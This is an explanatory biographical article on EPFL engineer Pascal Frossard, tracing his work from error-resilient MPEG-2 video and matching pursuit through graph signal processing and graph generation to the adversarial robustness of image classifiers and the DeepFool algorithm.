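# Pascal Frossard: from signal processing at EPFL to the robustness of deep networks

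## Doctorate and IBM: video that survives data loss

Pascal Frossard is a Swiss electrical engineer who heads the Signal Processing Laboratory LTS4 at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He received his master's degree there in 1997 and his doctorate in 2000. From 2001 to 2003 he worked on media coding and streaming at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York, and he has been on the EPFL faculty since 2003, according to the biography printed with Ortega, Frossard and colleagues (2018), *Graph Signal Processing*. He first worked on video sent over unreliable networks. He then helped develop graph signal processing, the analysis of values attached to the nodes of a network, and from about 2015 he and his students studied how small, deliberately computed changes to an image mislead deep neural networks.

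In signal processing, a signal is measured data, such as a sound, an image or a video, treated as a list of numbers. A grey image of 256 by 256 pixels, for example, is a list of 65,536 brightness values. Robustness is how little a system's output changes when something disturbs its input, so its exact meaning depends on the disturbance. In Frossard's early work, the disturbance is the loss of data packets on their way to the viewer, and the output is the picture on the screen. In his later work, the system is usually a classifier, a program that assigns an input such as an image to one of several classes, and the disturbance is a change to the pixels.

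### Why one lost packet spoils many frames

Frossard wrote his thesis, *Robust and Multiresolution Video Delivery*, under Murat Kunt, with support from Hewlett-Packard. The cover is dated 2000, but EPFL's repository lists the thesis as Frossard (2001). Two jury members, Olivier Verscheure of IBM and Pierre Vandergheynst of EPFL, were also his closest collaborators in these years.

The Internet drops packets whenever a router is overloaded, and a viewer in a live conversation cannot wait for them to be resent. Compression makes the damage worse. Uncompressed television video needs close to 170 megabits per second. MPEG-2, the standard used for DVDs and digital television, reduces this to between 3 and 6, largely by not storing most frames whole. An I-frame is stored whole. A P-frame mostly records how blocks of an earlier frame have moved and changed, and a B-frame does the same using both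 an earlier and a later frame.

Within a frame, MPEG-2 writes many values as differences from their neighbours and uses codes of varying length, so when a packet is lost, the decoder cannot locate the start of the next value. It skips ahead to the next slice header, a marker at which decoding can restart. A slice is usually one full row of blocks, 16 pixels high, and takes up about four packets at 5 megabits per second. A single loss can therefore wipe out a strip across the screen. If the strip is in an I-frame or a P-frame, the damage spreads to later frames that copy blocks from it, and lasts until freshly coded blocks replace them. Damage in a B-frame does not spread, because no other frame refers to it.

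### Dividing the bandwidth

The standard remedy is forward error correction, which sends extra data so that lost parts can be rebuilt. The sender groups packets into blocks of *n*, of which *k* carry video and the rest carry redundancy. If any *k* of the *n* arrive, the receiver can rebuild all the video in the block. But on a line of fixed capacity, each redundant packet takes the place of one that could have made the picture sharper. In *Joint Source/FEC Rate Selection for Quality-Optimal MPEG-2 Video Delivery*, Frossard and Verscheure (1999) looked for the best division between video and redundancy, and the answer became a chapter of the thesis.

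They needed to know how much each kind of damage hurts. They measured distortion with a program that models human vision, rather than by raw pixel error. For the damage done by compression alone they fitted the relation

D_source = a · R^b

where R is the video rate. On their test sequence b came out at −0.883, which means that doubling the rate cuts the distortion by a little under half. (They describe the decline as exponential, but the formula is a power law.)

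For the damage done by lost packets, they ran simulations on a 400-frame sequence and found that distortion grew in proportion to the number of lost pixels, with a correlation of about 0.992. Counting lost pixels then gives

D_loss = c · p · (1 + R / (2 · P · N · L))

Here p is the share of video packets still missing after error correction, L is the average number lost in a row, P is the packet size and N is the number of slices per second. The constant c depends on the scene and on how well the decoder hides gaps. The bracket is there because a run of losses destroys its own packets and, on average, another half a slice before decoding can restart. With four packets to a slice, the bracket becomes 1 + 2/L. One isolated loss then destroys three packets' worth of picture and two in a row destroy four, so scattered losses do the most damage for a given loss rate.

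The video rate, R, appears in both formulas, with opposite effects on quality. A higher rate improves the picture the sender transmits, but it also makes each slice longer, so each loss destroys more. If the loss rate stays the same, raising the video rate can leave the viewer with a worse picture.

The best setting is the pair *k* and *n* that minimizes the sum of the two distortions. Both are small whole numbers, so a computer can find the best pair numerically. For a skiing scene at 4 megabits per second, with 10% of packets lost one at a time, Frossard and Verscheure found that 4 packets in every 18 should be redundant. At 1% loss the figure fell to 1 in 20, and at 0.1% the best choice was no protection. The best setting also depended on the content. At 6 megabits per second and 10% loss, it was 7 redundant packets in 29 for a newsreader and 6 for a football match, because the football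 pictures needed more of the bits.

On a clip of five scenes, the adaptive setting did better than sending without protection and than two fixed schemes, one with a redundant packet in every ten and one with five in ten. The gain is shown only in frame-by-frame curves, with no average. The losses were simulated at rates of 1% and 10%, which the two engineers admitted were high for a network of the time except in short bursts. The method also requires the loss statistics and the scene's constants as inputs, which a working sender would have to estimate, for example from receivers' reports.

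Some losses get through any practical level of protection, so Frossard also altered the MPEG-2 encoder. While compressing, the new encoder simulates the loss of each block, applies the decoder's usual repair and weights the remaining damage by the probability of the loss. If the result exceeds a threshold, it inserts an extra slice header or codes the block without reference to other frames. At 6 megabits per second, this gave clearly better pictures than the standard encoder under medium and heavy loss, and about equal ones when losses were rare. The extra headers went mostly to busy regions, where a decoder cannot reconstruct the missing part from its surroundings.

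### Matching pursuit

This work still relied on a format in which frames depend on one another. In the second half of the thesis, Frossard dropped prediction between frames and encoded video with matching pursuit, an algorithm that Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang had published in 1993. It describes a signal step by step, each time choosing the best-fitting building block, or atom, from a large set called the dictionary. Each atom has length 1, and the dictionary holds more atoms than necessary.

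The procedure is short:

1. Start with the signal itself as the residual, the part not yet described.
2. Multiply the residual by each atom, number by number, and add up the products. This gives one coefficient per atom.
3. Choose the atom whose coefficient is largest, ignoring the sign.
4. Subtract that atom, multiplied by its coefficient, from the residual, and return to step 2.

Because what remains after each subtraction is at right angles to the chosen atom, the energy of the signal (the sum of its squared numbers) divides exactly:

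‖f‖² = c₀² + c₁² + … + c²_(N−1) + ‖R_N‖²

Here f is the signal, the c's are the coefficients of the N chosen atoms, and R_N is the residual left after N steps. Choosing the atom with the largest coefficient therefore always leaves the smallest residual.

For example, suppose the signal is (3, 4), with energy 9 + 16 = 25, and the dictionary has three atoms: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. Their coefficients are 3, 4 and 7/√2 (about 4.95). The algorithm chooses the third atom because its coefficient is largest, capturing 49/2 = 24.5 of the 25 units of energy. Without that atom, the best single choice would have been (0, 1), which captures only 16. The remainder is (−0.5, 0.5), with energy 0.5. The first two atoms now tie, and removing the remainder takes both, at 0.25 each.

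So with the larger dictionary, one step captures 98% of the signal, but a complete description takes three atoms instead of the two needed with (1, 0) and (0, 1) alone. The method behaves in much the same way on pictures, where it does well when there are bits for only a few atoms but loses its advantage when there are bits for many.

How fast the residual shrinks depends on the largest angle between any possible signal and its nearest atom. In the example, the worst direction is (1, −1), which lies 45 degrees from the nearest atom, so each step removes at least half of the remaining energy. Adding (1, −1)/√2 to the dictionary would halve that angle and raise the guaranteed reduction to 85%. Frossard found a way to compute this measure of redundancy for a general dictionary and used it to decide how many bits to give each coefficient.

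For images he chose atoms that look like short pieces of edge. They are smooth along one direction and rippled across it, and they can be moved, rotated, lengthened or narrowed. With 500 such atoms he rebuilt a standard test photograph, "Lena", at 29.7 decibels of PSNR. PSNR measures closeness to the original, and each extra decibel means about a fifth less squared error. The 1,500 largest coefficients of a wavelet transform, the main rival method, reached 28.5. He estimated that an atom needs about twice as many bits as a wavelet coefficient, so the advantage in bits is smaller than the threefold difference in number. When he compared actual bits, matching pursuit beat SPIHT, an efficient wavelet coder, only at compression ratios above about 150.

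For video, Frossard treated a short group of frames as a single block and gave each atom a position and duration in time as well as in space. A loss therefore removes some atoms from one group without affecting the next. Because atoms overlap, those that arrive may still convey part of a feature whose main atom is missing. Since the early atoms carry most of the energy, he proposed giving their packets stronger error correction. As an alternative, he designed a way to distribute the atoms so that every packet carries about the same energy and the network can treat all packets alike.

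### The patent and the later coders

At IBM, Frossard turned the scheme into a patent with Vandergheynst and Verscheure. The company filed *System and method for encoding three-dimensional signals using a matching pursuit algorithm* on 6 March 2002 and was granted the patent on 28 February 2006. Seven numbers specify each atom: two for its place in the frame, two for its length and width, one for its rotation, and two for when it appears and how long it stays. At any given time, an atom is either on or off. For its shape in space, the inventors replaced bell-shaped Gaussian curves with B-splines. Unlike Gaussians, B-splines fall all the way to zero, so a decoder has fewer pixels to compute. The inventors intended the method for uses where a powerful computer encodes once and many weaker devices decode.

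The algorithm gives the encoder much more work than the decoder. A decoder only has to draw the listed atoms and add them up, but an encoder must search the dictionary again for every atom. In his thesis, Frossard had shortened the search with a genetic algorithm, which tries promising combinations and may miss the best one. Figueras i Ventura, Vandergheynst and Frossard (2003), in *Low rate and scalable image coding with redundant representations*, returned to a full search and made it practical by using Fourier transforms to compute the products for all positions of an atom together. Encoding still took far more computation than a wavelet transform.

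Their image coder met JPEG-2000, the wavelet-based international standard, and SPIHT on common test pictures. For the examples they printed, the PSNR in decibels was as follows:

| Image and rate | Matching pursuit | JPEG-2000 | SPIHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, 256 × 256, 0.35 bits per pixel | 30.36 | 30.79 | 31.35 |
| Lena, 512 × 512, 0.16 bits per pixel | 31.06 | 31.93 | not given |
| Barbara, 256 × 256, 0.12 bits per pixel | 21.35 | 21.23 | 21.29 |

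Matching pursuit beat JPEG-2000 only at the lowest rates, partly because JPEG-2000 has a longer file header. SPIHT was ahead almost everywhere. As the rate rose, the quality of the matching pursuit images levelled off. Figueras i Ventura and colleagues attributed this to the greedy choice of atoms, and added that their method of coding coefficients was much less refined than those of wavelet coders at the time. They judged their pictures more pleasant to look at, because wavelets leave ripples around edges at low rates, but they supported this with sample images, not a panel of viewers. Flexibility was a clearer advantage, since a receiver can cut the file off at any point and still have the strongest atoms, or redraw the image at any size by multiplying the positions and scales of the atoms.

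*Flexible Motion-Adaptive Video Coding with Redundant Expansions* (Rahmoune, Vandergheynst and Frossard, 2004) brought back motion estimation, which the thesis had removed. The coder estimated how blocks move from frame to frame and let each atom follow that path through a group of 16 frames. To save time, the encoder ran a full search only in the frame with the most remaining energy, then tested the best candidates as moving atoms.

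On two standard clips, the coder was about 1 to 1.5 decibels better than MPEG-4 over a wide range of rates and at most about 1 decibel worse than H.264, then the state of the art, although neither of those standards had to produce a stream that a receiver could cut to size. Extra atoms still brought little improvement above roughly 500 kilobits per second, especially in textured areas such as grass, and Rahmoune and colleagues named the amount of computation as one of the main drawbacks. They suggested using the coder for low rates, or as a base layer beneath another system. Their experiments covered compression and resizing but not packet loss, so they do not show how well the moving atoms kept the robustness for which Frossard had first taken up the method.

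## The EPFL laboratory and signal processing on graphs

Frossard returned to EPFL in 2003 on a professorship from the Swiss National Science Foundation, according to his EPFL profile page, *Pascal Frossard*. His first doctoral students at LTS4 worked mainly on images and video. Dan Jurca, who graduated in 2007, worked on streaming video over several network paths at once, and Ivana Tosic (2009) on describing three-dimensional scenes from several camera images. Effrosyni Kokiopoulou (2009) looked for ways to compress data while keeping the differences between classes, so that a classifier can work on the compressed form. A few years later the laboratory began working on data with no regular layout.

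### Data without a grid

Most signal processing assumes evenly spaced data. Each sound sample has one sample before it and one after, and each pixel has neighbours above, below, left and right. Temperatures at weather stations, car counts at road junctions and activity levels in regions of the brain have no such arrangement.

*The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (2012), a tutorial Frossard wrote with David Shuman, Sunil Narang, Antonio Ortega and Pierre Vandergheynst, showed that even standard signal processing operations fail on graphs. An engineer can shift a sound three samples to the right, but "three to the right" has no meaning on a network of weather stations. Shrinking a signal by deleting every other sample fails too, because the junctions of a road network have no natural order. One could number the junctions and treat their values as a list, but the result would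 depend on an arbitrary numbering and ignore which junctions the roads connect.

Graph signal processing therefore keeps the list of values and adds a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. Each link between nodes i and j has a weight W_ij, which is large when the two are closely related. Where the application supplies no weights, a common choice is

W_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2θ²) if d_ij ≤ κ, and 0 otherwise

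Here d_ij is the distance between the nodes, θ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and κ is the distance beyond which there is no link.

### Measuring smoothness

The central object is the graph Laplacian, the matrix

L = D − W

where W holds the weights and D is a diagonal matrix with the sum of each node's weights. Multiplying a signal x by L compares every node with its neighbours, since entry i of Lx is the sum of W_ij · (x_i − x_j) over the neighbours j. Multiplying by x once more gives a single number for the whole signal:

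xᵀLx = sum over all links of W_ij · (x_i − x_j)²

The number is zero when all connected nodes have the same value and small when strongly linked nodes have similar values, so a smaller number means a smoother signal.

In a graph of three weather stations in a line, with a link of weight 1 between neighbours, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). If the temperatures are 10, 11 and 13 degrees, the squared differences across the links add up to 1² + 2² = 5. If the last two stations swap readings, the sum is 3² + 2² = 13. Both signals contain the same values, but the second is rougher on this graph. Shuman and his co-authors also showed that roughness depends on the graph by placing one signal on three graphs with different links, which gave values of 0.14, 1.31 and 1.81.

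### Frequencies and filters

The ordinary Fourier transform splits a signal into waves, from slow to fast. On a graph, the eigenvectors of L take the place of the waves. These are patterns u that L only rescales, so that Lu = λu. For a pattern of length 1, λ equals uᵀLu, so it measures the pattern's roughness. The graph Fourier transform computes one coefficient for each pattern, as matching pursuit does for its atoms. It needs no search, however, because the patterns are at right angles to one another and there are exactly as many as there are nodes.

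The three stations have three patterns. Squaring the coefficients shows how much of each signal's energy lies in each one:

| Pattern | λ | Energy in 10, 11, 13 | Energy in 10, 13, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 385.33 | 385.33 |
| (1, 0, −1)/√2 | 1 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, −2, 1)/√6 | 3 | 0.17 | 4.17 |

The constant pattern carries the average, which is the same for both signals. The rest of the first signal lies mostly in the slow pattern, and the rest of the second mostly in the fast one. Multiplying the energy in each pattern by that pattern's λ and adding the results gives 5 and 13 again.

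A filter multiplies each coefficient by a factor that depends on λ and then puts the signal back together. One use is to make measurements robust, where the disturbance is random noise in the readings. Given noisy readings y, one looks for the signal f that minimizes

‖f − y‖² + γ · fᵀLf

The first term keeps f close to the readings, the second makes it smooth, and γ sets the balance between them. The solution multiplies each coefficient by 1/(1 + γλ), so the average stays the same and the fastest-varying patterns shrink most. With γ = 1, the readings 10, 13 and 11 become 10.875, 11.75 and 11.375, and the roughness falls from 13 to about 0.9. This is an improvement only if neighbouring stations really do have similar temperatures. If the middle station was actually warmer, the filter has reduced a real difference.

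Shuman and colleagues tried the filter on a photograph with added noise. They linked each pixel to its eight neighbours and gave a link a low weight where the brightness changed sharply. The filter smoothed within regions much more than across edges, while a standard Gaussian blur strong enough to remove the noise also softened the outlines. They judged the results by eye and compared the filter only with this simple blur.

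Finding all the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L takes too much computation on a large graph. A filter that is a polynomial in L of degree K can be applied without them, and its output at each node depends only on the values at nodes at most K links away. This later made such filters useful in neural networks.

### The 2018 overview: debts and limits

Ortega and Frossard reviewed the field in 2018 with Jelena Kovačević, José Moura and Vandergheynst, and credited much of it to earlier fields. Mathematicians had long studied the eigenvectors of the Laplacian in spectral graph theory. Machine-learning researchers had used them to group data and to spread a few known labels across many unlabelled examples. Engineers had built compression and denoising methods for irregularly placed sensors, and computer-graphics researchers had smoothed the meshes that represent solid objects. The graph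 Fourier transform appeared in a 2011 article on wavelets by David Hammond, Vandergheynst and Rémi Gribonval. The tutorial mainly brought these ideas and methods together and addressed signal-processing problems, such as how to sample or compress data on a graph, that machine-learning researchers had seldom studied.

A second school, around Moura, started from the weight matrix W instead of the Laplacian. On a ring of nodes with one-way links, multiplying by W moves every value to the next node, which is the delay of ordinary signal processing. This version also works when links have a direction, as when one person follows another online. The Laplacian in its usual form requires two-way links, but its frequencies are always real numbers, so they can be ordered.

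By 2018 researchers had applied graph signal processing in all three settings where grid methods fail. Engineers could look for faulty readings in sensor networks by keeping only the high frequencies and flagging large values. For traffic, researchers had approximated an hour of taxi pickups at 13,679 Manhattan intersections with 50 coefficients. In brain studies the nodes are regions and the links are the connections between them, so low frequencies mean that regions that are well connected to each other behave alike. One group found that people learned an unfamiliar motor task better when more of their brain signal lay in the low frequencies.

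The five engineers acknowledged that they had no general rule for choosing between the Laplacian, the weight matrix and their variants, each of which defines frequency differently. Even after that choice, the transform may not be unique. If the three stations form a triangle instead of a line, the values of λ are 0, 3 and 3, and many different pairs of perpendicular patterns fit the repeated value. Two researchers can therefore get different coefficients from the same data. Graphs with one-way links may lack a full set of eigenvectors, and the standard workaround is numerically unstable. Ortega and Frossard considered the theory of sampling well understood but its practical relevance still an open question, because real measurements only roughly match the signals it assumes.

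### Learning the graph from the data

All of this assumes that a suitable graph is available, but often there is none, or the obvious one is wrong. A graph based on distance would link two Swiss stations a few kilometres apart even if one is in a valley and the other on a summit. *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations* (Dong, Thanou and colleagues, 2014) addresses the reverse problem of finding the graph on which many given signals are smooth. Xiaowen Dong and Dorina Thanou were doctoral students of Frossard's, and Vandergheynst was again a co-author.

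Many graphs can fit the same data, so the method needs an assumption about how the signals arise. Dong and his co-authors supposed that each one is a random mixture of the graph's patterns, with less energy at higher frequencies, plus noise. This leads to the problem of minimizing

‖X − Y‖² + α · tr(YᵀLY) + β · ‖L‖²

The columns of X are the measured signals, and the columns of Y are cleaned versions of them. The middle term adds up the roughness of all the cleaned signals. A graph without links would make this term zero, so the method fixes the total weight of the links in advance. The last term discourages concentrating that weight on a few links.

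Solving for L and Y together is hard, but solving for either one is easy when the other is fixed. The algorithm starts with Y = X, then alternates between finding the best graph for the current Y and denoising the signals on that graph with the filter 1/(1 + αλ). It usually converges within a few rounds, though possibly to a local optimum. Large graphs take a lot of computation because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of nodes.

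To test their method against known answers, the four researchers generated 100 signals on each of several artificial 20-node graphs and tried to recover the links. They compared their method with one by Brenden Lake and Joshua Tenenbaum, and with a simple one that links nodes whose values are strongly correlated. They scored each method by its F-measure, which combines the share of learned links that are correct with the share of true links found, and has a maximum of 1.

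| Graph to recover | Dong and colleagues | Lake and Tenenbaum | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered points, near ones linked | 0.848 | 0.816 | 0.819 |
| Links placed at random | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.702 |
| Network grown around hubs | 0.934 | 0.839 | 0.682 |
| Swiss weather stations | 0.837 | 0.805 | not given |

The advantage is large only for the network with hubs. The artificial signals also came from the model that the new method assumes. The researchers tuned every method to the setting that scored best against the true graph, which is impossible when the graph is unknown.

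The researchers tested the algorithm on real data from 89 weather stations. Given the average temperature of each month between 1981 and 2010, it had to find out which stations behave alike. Because there is no true graph for this data, the researchers built a reference graph by linking stations whose altitudes differ by less than 300 metres. The learned graph agreed with it fairly well, even though the algorithm had received neither altitudes nor positions. When the researchers split the learned graph into two groups, one held mainly mountain stations and the other mainly low ones, including stations on Alpine valley floors that are close to the peaks on a map.

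They also applied it to the results of 37 Swiss popular initiatives in the 26 cantons. The learned graph split into three groups. One contained all the French-speaking cantons and Basel-Stadt, another contained most of the German-speaking cantons and Italian-speaking Ticino, and the smallest contained five conservative cantons, including Uri and Schwyz. They checked this grouping against the February 2014 vote on the initiative "Against mass immigration", which was not in the data. The cantons divided for and against along the same lines, except for Zürich and Zug. This is plausible support, but one vote and a familiar political map are a weaker test than the stations.

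*Learning graphs from data* (2018) starts from a more general assumption than smoothness. It models a signal as a sum of atoms, as in matching pursuit, but with atoms that depend on the graph. Finding a good description of the signals then helps to find the graph.

### From filters to generated graphs

The polynomial filters also led to neural networks for graphs. An image network slides small filters over the pixel grid and learns their values from examples. A graph has no such grid, so a network can instead use polynomials in L and learn their coefficients. By 2018, as Ortega and Frossard reported, researchers had used such networks to predict the properties of molecules and to forecast traffic.

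Frossard's group has since moved on to programs that produce new graphs. *From topology learning to graph generation* (Dong, Wai and colleagues, 2026), a review that Thanou also co-wrote, connects this with the earlier work. It describes a hidden rule that produces graphs, each of which produces signals. Learning a graph from temperatures means inferring the graph from its signals, and learning to generate graphs means inferring the rule from the graphs it produced.

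In 2023, Clément Vignac, Frossard and others presented DiGress, a diffusion model that generates graphs. During training, a program corrupts example graphs step by step by randomly changing the types of their nodes and links, and a neural network learns to reverse these changes. The network can then build a new graph from pure noise. In DeFoG (2025), Yiming Qin, Manuel Madeira, Thanou and Frossard replaced the fixed steps with changes in continuous time, a technique known as flow matching. *Embedded Graph Flows for Categorical Graph Generation* (2026) lists flexible sampling among DeFoG's features. Another paper from the group, for a 2026 conference, deals with graphs whose links have a direction, which had been difficult to handle with the Laplacian.

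Node numbering is arbitrary, as the tutorial had warned, and twenty nodes can be numbered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways without changing the graph. DeFoG's network treats all numberings alike, a property called equivariance, but this slows its training. In *Balancing Symmetry and Efficiency in Graph Flow Matching*, Honoré, Carballo-Castro and colleagues (2026) tried relaxing this property. They gave each node a distinct code so that the network could tell the nodes apart, and in some runs they reshuffled the numbering at intervals.

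They tested this on random graphs made up of communities and scored the share of generated graphs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Standard DeFoG reached 0.900 after 21,000 passes through the data. With the codes and no reshuffling, the network reached 0.925 after 4,000 passes, but with longer training it began to reproduce training graphs. Weaker codes and gradually more frequent reshuffling gave the best score, 0.975, after 9,000 passes. The scores differ by multiples of 0.025, which would fit a sample of 40 generated graphs. If so, the best setting beat the standard one by only three graphs. On simpler graphs, such as trees, Honoré and colleagues found smaller gains and concluded that equivariance still mattered there.

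### Honours and offices

Most of Frossard's awards are for his earlier work. He received an IBM Faculty Award in 2005 and IBM Research's Exploratory Stream Analytics Innovation Award in 2008. His EPFL profile and the biography printed with the Ortega and Frossard paper list both awards but don't give IBM's reasons. "Semantic coding by supervised dimensionality reduction", which he published with Kokiopoulou in 2008, won the 2011 best paper award of *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia*, according to EPFL's *Best Paper Award*. The graph tutorial won the 2016 best paper award of *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *2016 signal processing society award recipients* (2017).

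He has also chaired two committees in the IEEE, the international engineers' association. He led its technical committee on image, video and multidimensional signal processing in 2014 and 2015, and the steering committee of its multimedia communications committee from 2012 to 2014. He has been an associate editor of five IEEE journals, beginning with *Transactions on Multimedia* in 2004, and was technical program chair of the IEEE's image processing conference in 2014. EPFL promoted him from associate to full professor in 2020, praising his interest in applying signal processing to intelligent systems and biomedicine (EPFL, 2020).

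The IEEE made him a Fellow from 1 January 2018, a grade it gives each year to at most one in a thousand of its voting members. The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *39 SPS Members Elevated to Fellow* cites his "contributions to adaptive image and video representation, coding and communication". The citation does not mention graphs or deep networks, although by then he and his students had been publishing on the weaknesses of image classifiers for more than two years.

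## The turn to deep networks: DeepFool and universal perturbations

Frossard's group came to deep networks through an older problem in image analysis. When an object turns or moves within a picture, most pixel values change, but a classifier should still assign the same label. In 2009 Frossard and Kokiopoulou published a method for comparing two patterns that may differ by such a transformation. In 2013 Frossard and Alhussein Fawzi, one of his doctoral students, published a way to align images by describing them, as in matching pursuit, with atoms from a dictionary.

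Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that an accurate deep network can still be extremely sensitive to small changes in its input, which they reported in "Intriguing properties of neural networks". When they changed photographs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference, the networks misclassified them, in one case labeling a school bus an ostrich.

The group described this weakness geometrically. An image of d pixel values is a point in a space with d dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own answer, and the surface where the answer changes is the decision boundary. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to move the point across that boundary. A classifier's robustness to such perturbations is the average length, across inputs, of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer.

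Frossard (2017) gave his reasons for taking up the subject in *Robustness of classifiers*, a talk at Google in Zurich on 19 January 2017. Deep networks had become surprisingly accurate, but he said that deep learning was not the same as deep understanding and that designing a network was often an art. He wanted to understand existing classifiers in depth and perhaps build better ones. He credited the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues. His slide of main research topics still listed only image and video processing and graph signal processing, with classification as part of the work on images.

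### Limits for simple classifiers

The group began with theory. In *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, presented at a workshop in Lille, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) asked whether only deep networks have this weakness and whether any training method could remove it. The third researcher was Omar Fawzi of the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon. They looked for exact answers in classifiers with simple formulas, and gave the proofs and experiments in a longer paper they had posted in February.

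Their main example is a set of tiny pictures, each with one vertical or one horizontal line. In the smallest version, a picture has four pixels, two with the value 1 (the line) and two with the value 0. The researchers added 0.05 to every pixel of the vertical pictures and subtracted 0.05 from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, cannot detect the direction of the line, but it can classify every picture correctly by total brightness, which is 2.2 for vertical pictures and 1.8 for horizontal ones. Darkening each pixel of a vertical picture by 0.05, a change of length 0.1, brings it to the classifier's boundary. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction itself. It is also perfectly accurate, but changing its answer takes a perturbation of length 0.71, so it is about seven times as robust.

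For linear classifiers and two equally common classes, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that

robustness ≤ ½ · ‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 4 · M · R

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average images of the two classes, M is the greatest length an image can have, and R is the error rate. If the average images are close together, a linear classifier with few errors cannot be robust, however it is trained. In the four-pixel example, R is 0 and the average images are 0.2 apart, so the limit is 0.1, which the brightness classifier reaches. Quadratic classifiers have a similar limit, but it depends on how pairs of pixels vary together. On many datasets it is much higher than the linear limit.

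The three researchers also tested how well classifiers could tell a 4 from a 5 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They scaled every image to length 1. For random noise, they measured the length at which the noise changed the classifier's answer 1% of the time.

| Classifier | Test error | Robustness to adversarial perturbations | Robustness to random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
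| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 2.15 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 |

The nearest image of the other digit was 0.72 away on average, and a change about a ninth that size, in the right direction, was enough to change the linear classifier's answer. Random noise had to be about twelve times as large as that change to have the same effect. The theory predicts a large gap, because for linear classifiers the ratio between the two kinds of robustness grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions. When there are many dimensions, very little of a random change points towards the boundary.

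Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers are vulnerable because they are not flexible enough for their task. Szegedy's group had suggested the opposite, that deep networks were vulnerable because they were so complex. Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors had independently attributed the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of deep networks, which is closer to the EPFL view. But the EPFL proofs for specific classifiers cover only linear and quadratic ones. Deep networks are far more flexible than either and are still easy to mislead, so the theory did not settle whether a lack of flexibility explains their weakness.

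### Rotations, shifts and changes of size

In July 2015 the group returned to its older question, again looking for the smallest sufficient change. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures how far one must rotate, shift or resize an image before a classifier assigns it a different label. These changes transform the whole image rather than altering its pixels arbitrarily.

Degrees of rotation and pixels of shift are different units, so the two engineers needed a common measure. They transformed the image gradually, added up the small pixel differences along the way, and defined the distance as the total along the shortest such path. Comparing only the original and final images does not work, because once an object no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further leaves the pixel difference the same. Their algorithm explores transformations in order of distance and stops at the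 first one that changes the classifier's answer.

On MNIST, a small convolutional network (the usual kind of image network) scored 1.5 and a linear classifier 0.6, where a higher score means more tolerance. Training on slightly distorted copies of the digits raised the score of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, by around 50%, above that of the convolutional network without such training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adding a third layer to a network lowered its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but made it much more tolerant. Even so, Fawzi and Frossard could hardly see the combination of rotation, shift and resizing that changed the three-layer network's answer for a typical photograph. Fawzi's doctoral thesis, *Robust image classification* (2016), also covered random noise, partly hidden objects and changes of lighting.

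### DeepFool

To study arbitrary pixel changes in large networks, the group needed a better way to find the smallest change that would fool one. The method of Szegedy and colleagues was too slow for large collections of images. Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method was quick but coarse. It takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. In November 2015, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli, another of Frossard's doctoral students, proposed a fast and fairly precise algorithm with Fawzi and Frossard in *DeepFool*. They presented it in June 2016 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

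They defined the robustness of a classifier k at an image x as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ such that k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

DeepFool defines a classifier's robustness at an image as the length of the smallest perturbation r that changes the classifier's answer. For the classifier as a whole, it divides this length by the length of the image and averages over many images.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the answer depends on the sign of f(x) = w·x + b, and the boundary is a flat surface. The shortest way to it is a straight line at right angles:

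r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

For the linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input x = (3, 4) gives f(x) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since ‖w‖² = 25, the perturbation is r = −(20/25) · (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2). It moves the input to (0.6, 0.8), where f is 0, and its length of 4 is the shortest that reaches the boundary.

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so this formula does not apply directly. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point and moves to the boundary of that approximation. It repeats this from each new point until the network's answer changes. With a single input number, this is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. For f(x) = x² − 1, the steps from x = 3 lead to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.01, approaching the true boundary at 1. Because the steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, DeepFool lengthens the whole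 perturbation by 2% at the end, which here moves the point across the boundary to 0.97.

When there are many classes, the algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary of each competing class and moves toward the nearest one. According to Frossard's slides, two steps were enough on average, while a single step of any length failed for almost half of the images.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that DeepFool is greedy, like the choice of atoms in matching pursuit. It takes the best step from each point, which does not guarantee the smallest perturbation overall. Its result is therefore an upper bound on robustness, since a smaller perturbation may also fool the network.

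They compared DeepFool with both earlier methods. The sizes below are percentages of the image's length, and the times are for one image. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet are large networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

| Network and data | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 110 ms | 100%, 20 ms | 25%, over 4 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11%, 50 ms | 39%, 10 ms | 12%, over 2 s |
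| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27%, 510 ms | 3.5%, 50 ms | not given |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 800 ms | 4.7%, 80 ms | not given |

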